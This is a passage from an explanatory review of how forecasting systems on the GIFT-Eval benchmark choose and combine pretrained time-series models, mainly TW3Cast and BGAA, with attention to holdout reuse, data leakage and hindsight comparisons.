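Since TimesFM-3 may have been trained on M4 data, Ebrahim and colleagues also tested on 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after its documented real-world training data ends. ARIMA had a MASE of 0.540, the combination 0.556 and TimesFM-3 0.607, but the differences were again not significant. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average error. For example, after the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, it forecast that rates would keep falling much further than they did.

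## TW3Cast and BGAA: choosing forecasts on GIFT-Eval from training data alone

No pretrained model is the most accurate on all of GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks, so many entries at the top of its leaderboard select or average models for each task. Developers must make these choices using only data from before the test windows. *TW3Cast* (Thierry and Rochet, 2026) describes a system built around this restriction. Backtest-Gated Augmentation Averaging (BGAA) instead uses a single model and chooses between forecasts made from altered versions of its input.

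### TW3Cast's backtest and its table

TW3Cast starts from six public models: Chronos-2, two versions of TiRex, TimesFM-2.5, a fine-tuned Toto and a fine-tuned Chronos-2. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on selected data. For each task, Thierry and Rochet cut 100 to 600 windows from the end of the training data, because older patterns may no longer apply. They fine-tune more models, called specialists, on the remaining training data. Each specialist takes two to seven minutes to fine-tune.

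TW3Cast first compares the public models on the backtest windows, in what the paper calls a tournament. If two models' scores are within 3% of each other, the one with the lower quantile loss wins. If an average of the pool's two largest models scores within 5% of the winner, TW3Cast uses the average instead, since such a narrow win is usually noise. A specialist, alone or in a blend, can replace the tournament's choice if it scores better on the same windows.

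The result is a fixed table:

| Forecast used | Tasks |
|---|---|
| One specialist | 16 |
| Blend with at least one specialist | 32 |
| Blend of public models only | 22 |
| Tournament's choice | 27 |

The blends average the quantiles of two to four models with equal weights. Thierry and Rochet use their data to choose the models in each blend but not to estimate weights, citing the forecast combination puzzle. The table stays fixed at test time, but safety checks can switch models for a single window if the usual one does very badly on that window's recent history.

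### Testing the selection rule on later windows

The 3% and 5% thresholds are also choices that could overfit. Thierry and Rochet set them with a second-level backtest, in which a selection rule chooses a forecast using the older windows and they score that choice on the newer ones. They repeat this over hundreds of draws. One draw might look like this:

| | Error on older windows | Error on newer windows |
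|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Model B | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Average of A and B | 0.82 | 0.81 |

A rule that takes the lowest error chooses model A and scores 0.86. The 5% rule chooses the average, because its error of 0.82 is only 2.5% above model A's 0.80, and scores 0.81. An ordinary backtest could never show the 5% rule doing better, because it scores both rules on the windows used for choosing, where no rule can beat taking the lowest error.

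Thierry and Rochet developed all their margins, tie-breaks and safety thresholds on the second-level backtest, so its scores are also subject to holdout reuse. Its hundreds of draws reuse the same few hundred windows, so they are far from independent. The paper acknowledges that an abrupt change between the training and test data would defeat both levels.

### The 12% margin for models that have seen the series

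To allow for memorisation, the tournament requires a model that Thierry and Rochet trained themselves to have an error at least 12% lower than the best public model's, and a quantile loss no higher. If the best public model's error is 0.80, the locally trained model's must be below 0.704.

A single margin is too strict for some models and too lenient for others. For example, if memorisation lowers a model's backtest error by 3%, from a true error of 0.74 to 0.718, the rule rejects the model although it is better than the public model. If memorisation lowers another model's error by 20%, from 0.84 to 0.672, the rule accepts it although it is worse than the public model. The effects of training overlap varied even more in the Moirai tests on Seattle traffic. The second-level backtest can't identify the right margin for a model that has memorised both the older and the newer windows, because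 its false advantage would appear to persist.

The paper's rule for admitting specialists has no such margin and prefers the specialist when the scores are comparable. This is reasonable if the specialists never trained on the backtest windows. But Thierry and Rochet also trained some specialists on related datasets, whose data could cover the same dates as those windows.

Two of the public models may also have an unfair advantage. The leaderboard lists both the Toto and the Chronos-2 variant as fine-tuned, and *Toto 2.0* (2026) defines this label as covering any system that uses GIFT-Eval's training data. Those data made up 15% of the mix used to fine-tune Toto, and TW3Cast's backtest windows come from the same source. Toto may therefore have been trained on some of the windows it forecasts in the backtest. The margin does not account for this, because it applies only to locally trained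 models.

Sharing specialists between horizons can leak test data into training. For example, one fine-tuned Toto model helps forecast 15-minute electricity data at both the medium and the long horizon. With GIFT-Eval's maximum of 20 windows, the test period is the last 9,600 steps for a 480-step horizon and the last 14,400 for a 720-step horizon. A model fine-tuned on everything before the shorter test period would have seen the first 4,800 steps of the longer one. Thierry and Rochet state that they trained only on the provided training splits, but they don't say which horizon's split they used for a shared model.

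### What the ranks show

Thierry and Rochet compared TW3Cast with the 129 complete public entries available on 14 September 2026, ranking all 130 by MASE on each task. TW3Cast had the third-best mean rank.

| Forecasts used | Mean rank, all 97 tasks | Mean rank, the 27 tournament tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| Tournament on every task | 38.0 | 19.8 |
| Best single model (fine-tuned Toto) | 33.8 | 28.1 |

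Choosing among the public models by backtest tournament was worse overall than using the fine-tuned Toto everywhere. It was better only on the 27 tasks where the full system also used the tournament. On the other 70, these figures imply a mean rank of about 45 for the tournament and 19 for the full system. The median improvement in MASE there was only 2.0%, so small differences in accuracy move an entry many places in this crowded ranking.

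The full system beat the tournament on 69 of those 70 tasks, an unusually good record for choices made on earlier data. If each choice had independently had a 90% chance of beating the tournament, the system would have won on 69 or more tasks less than 1% of the time. Fine-tuning and averaging may help on almost every task, which would have made the choices easy. Leakage between horizons could also have contributed on some tasks. The released files let others reproduce the leaderboard figures, but the paper's list of those files does not mention the backtest scores behind each choice.

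Thierry and Rochet also compared TW3Cast with the public model that had the lowest test error on each task, which could only be picked after testing. TW3Cast was better on 37 tasks and more than 10% worse on 30. Not all of these 30 are mistakes, because some of the public model's lead is luck. It was picked for having the best of six noisy scores, and many tasks have only one or two test windows.

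### Whether adding a model can do harm

According to Thierry and Rochet, adding a model "never degrades the system on its selection criterion". This is true because a new model enters the table only if it improves the backtest score. The system's forecasts of new data could still get worse.

Suppose the current forecast for a task has a true error of 0.80 and a backtest score of exactly 0.80. The developers then try models with a true error of 0.81, whose backtest scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each model has a 31% chance of scoring below 0.80 and replacing the current forecast. The chance that at least one model scores below 0.80 is 84% after five attempts, and it is nearly certain after 20. The best of the 20 would score about 0.77 on the backtest, so the error would appear to fall by 0.03 when it had actually risen by 0.01.

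This is holdout reuse, and it is easy to do because fine-tuning takes little compute. Thierry and Rochet fine-tuned three kinds of model, used several random seeds for unstable tasks and extended a training run only if it was already ahead. They do not report how many candidates they tried. The noise may be small with hundreds of windows per task, but the windows all come from the end of the training data and share whatever was unusual about that period.

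The GIFT-Eval test is somewhat reassuring because the table as a whole did well on later data. Developers who keep adding models after that test have no such check. They could create one by using only the older windows to decide which models to admit, and regularly comparing the current table with an earlier version on the newest windows.

### BGAA: altering the history and keeping what would have worked

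*A Verifier from the Past* (Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BGAA, which needs no second model or fine-tuning. It gives one pretrained model up to 51 altered versions of the same history. One version keeps only the latest half, another replaces the values with the changes between them, and another removes the seasonal pattern. BGAA then converts each forecast back to the original scale, for example by restoring the seasonal pattern. A few versions alter the forecast instead of the history, such as by replacing negative values with zero.

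To decide which versions to use, BGAA takes past windows from before the test and forecasts from three earlier origins within each. Let Lⱼ(0) be the mean absolute error with the original history in window j, averaged over the three origins, and Lⱼ(g) the error with version g. Over m windows, the score is

score(g) = (1/m) Σ [Lⱼ(0) − Lⱼ(g)] / Lⱼ(0).

BGAA keeps up to three versions with the highest positive scores and averages their forecasts with the original one, using equal weights. An example with two windows shows the calculation, although the standard rule requires at least eight:

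| Version | Error, window 1 | Error, window 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original history | 10 | 4 | – |
| Latest half only | 8 | 4.4 | (0.20 − 0.10)/2 = 0.05 |
| Seasonal pattern removed | 9 | 4.8 | (0.10 − 0.20)/2 = −0.05 |

BGAA keeps the first altered version and drops the second. The second has a lower total error than the original (13.8 against 14), but the score measures relative changes, so the 20% increase in error in window 2 outweighs the 10% decrease in window 1.

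As in FFORMA, the average's absolute error can't exceed its members' average absolute error. Averaging the original forecast with the "latest half" forecast therefore lowers the relative error on these windows by at least 0.05/2, or 2.5%. As with TW3Cast's admission rule, the guarantee covers only the windows used for choosing. It applies to averages of quantiles, but the version Choudhry and colleagues deploy averages whole probability distributions.

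BGAA chooses once per task, using windows from all the task's series. On 41 tasks with Chronos-2, this pooling lowered MASE by 0.9%, while choosing separately for each series lowered it by 0.2%. As with FFORMA, pooling helps when each series has too few windows to determine which forecast suits it.

### Gains from the backtest

BGAA lowered MASE on GIFT-Eval by 0.5% to 1.0% on average, depending on the model. With Chronos-2, it improved 55 tasks but worsened 38. The most thorough setting needs eight to ten times as many model runs.

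Control experiments with Chronos-2 show that the gain came from choosing well, not just from averaging more forecasts. With two altered versions per task, BGAA lowered MASE by 0.8%, while choosing the two at random raised it by 4.8%. Averaging forecasts from almost identical copies of the history changed MASE by only 0.03%.

Choudhry and colleagues designed the set of versions using Chronos-2 and labelled validation data from 15 GIFT-Eval tasks. They then applied it unchanged to three other models and to two other benchmarks, fev-bench and BOOM, which contains software-monitoring data. MASE fell in every case, by 1.3% to 5.9% on the other benchmarks, so the gains extended beyond the 15 tasks used to design the set.

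The evidence that equal weights beat learned ones here is weaker. On 30 tasks, BGAA lowered MASE by 3.8%, compared with about 3.0% for weights fitted to the same backtest forecasts with a penalty against overfitting. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Choudhry and colleagues had picked tasks on which BGAA gained most, which favours BGAA.

### What a hindsight comparison can show

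To see how much better a selection could be, Choudhry and colleagues selected using the test outcomes on the 53 tasks with enough windows to split in two. The table gives the reduction in a quantile score relative to the unaltered model.

| Model | BGAA | Best version per task | Best version per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | 19.4% |
| TiRex-2 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 16.6% |
| PatchTST-FM | 0.4% | 1.4% | 17.5% |
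| Toto 2.0 (313 million parameters) | 0.6% | 1.4% | 16.6% |

For the middle column, they chose one version using half of the test windows and scored it on the other half, then swapped the halves. For the last column, they chose the version with the lowest loss in each window after seeing that window's outcome.

Luck alone can produce gains as large as the 17% to 19% in the last column, so those figures don't show that a better selection method could achieve them. Suppose all 52 forecasts, including the original, are equally good, and their losses in any one window vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 8%. The lowest of the 52 losses is then about 2.3 standard deviations below the average. Choosing that forecast afterwards gives an apparent gain of 18%, although no method could gain anything by choosing in advance. This is only an illustration, because real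 forecasts from one model have correlated losses.

Some of the gap may still be real. With Chronos-2, the median rank correlation between the versions' backtest scores and their later errors was 0.63 per task and 0.25 per window. Past errors therefore help predict how the versions will rank in a single window, but much less well than across a task. The lower correlation is partly due to noise, since the ranking in a single window is unreliable. The hindsight figure isn't a strict upper limit, because an average of several forecasts can be better than every one of them.

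The middle column is better evidence of room for improvement, because choosing and scoring on different windows removes most of the luck. When Choudhry and colleagues used the same windows for both, the apparent gains were 1.3 to 2.5 times as large. But the result depends on the score, since by MASE, BGAA did better than the best version per task with both Chronos-2 (0.9% against 0.8%) and Toto (1.1% against 0.7%).

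Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *Think Before You Forecast*. Using six models and six datasets, they compared ways to combine 80 forecasts, each time from a single frozen model.

| How the 80 forecasts were used | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Best single forecast on validation data | 2.6% |
| Equal weights | 3.5% |
| Learned weights | 6.4% |
| Best learned combination | 8.1% |
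| Best forecast chosen with hindsight | 26.1% |

Liang and colleagues found that the hindsight error kept falling as they added forecasts. They took this as a sign that their methods had failed to exploit useful forecasts, but the error would also fall if the added forecasts contained nothing useful.

### What other systems disclose about their selection data

Several other systems from 2026 learn to select or weight pretrained models. Their descriptions generally say they learned from training data, but that doesn't establish whether the forecasts they learned from were held out or whether test scores influenced other choices.

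Ning, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give one of the fullest accounts in *TimeRouter*. Their system uses boosted trees to predict which of four frozen models will be most accurate, and falls back on a weighted average when the prediction is uncertain. They trained it on about 155,000 examples from GIFT-Eval's training split and set the fallback thresholds by cross-validation that kept each task's examples together. Its MASE on GIFT-Eval, relative to a seasonal naive forecast, was 0.6765 (lower is better), compared with 0.6978 for Chronos-2 alone. Another type of boosted tree would have scored slightly better, at 0.6762, which suggests that they didn't choose the trees by test score. They learned the rule without test data, but they chose the four models partly for their strong leaderboard results, which are test scores. This matters when comparing the system with the next-best of its kind, which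 scored almost the same, at 0.6768.

*Toto 2.0* describes FnF, a version of FFORMA that weights ten pretrained models with a separate set of trees for each of 20 combinations of frequency and horizon. The description mentions training windows but doesn't explain how they were held out from the models or divided for tuning.

Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues (2026) add further layers in *OpenTSLM TeeMoE*. They fitted one combination of eight models on 576,920 windows, blended it with FnF using a single weight learned from training data, and trained a language model to adjust the result. FnF had already learned from GIFT-Eval's training data, so it may have received too much weight unless that weight was learned on separate windows, as in AutoGluon's third layer. On 25 September, the system ranked just ahead of TW3Cast, with a mean rank of 19.99 against 20.34.

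*REATS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to set the weights for each forecast. The model's training examples contain the weights that would have been best in hindsight, and it also receives the best weights for similar past series. The researchers took both from training data and excluded each series from its own list of similar cases, which prevents one obvious leak. But if they fitted the smaller forecasting networks in the pool to the same training examples, the weights would still favour the networks that overfit most.

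For some systems, outsiders can't check the selection. Thierry and Rochet found no public description of the method behind the second-placed entry on their leaderboard. Ning and colleagues report that no code has been released to reproduce inference for three competing systems (TSOrchestra, Synapse and ZooCast), and that the exact GIFT-Eval configuration for a fourth, TimeCopilot, has not been released either. However, *TimeCopilot* (2025) links to what it describes as the full experiment, an ensemble of Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex.
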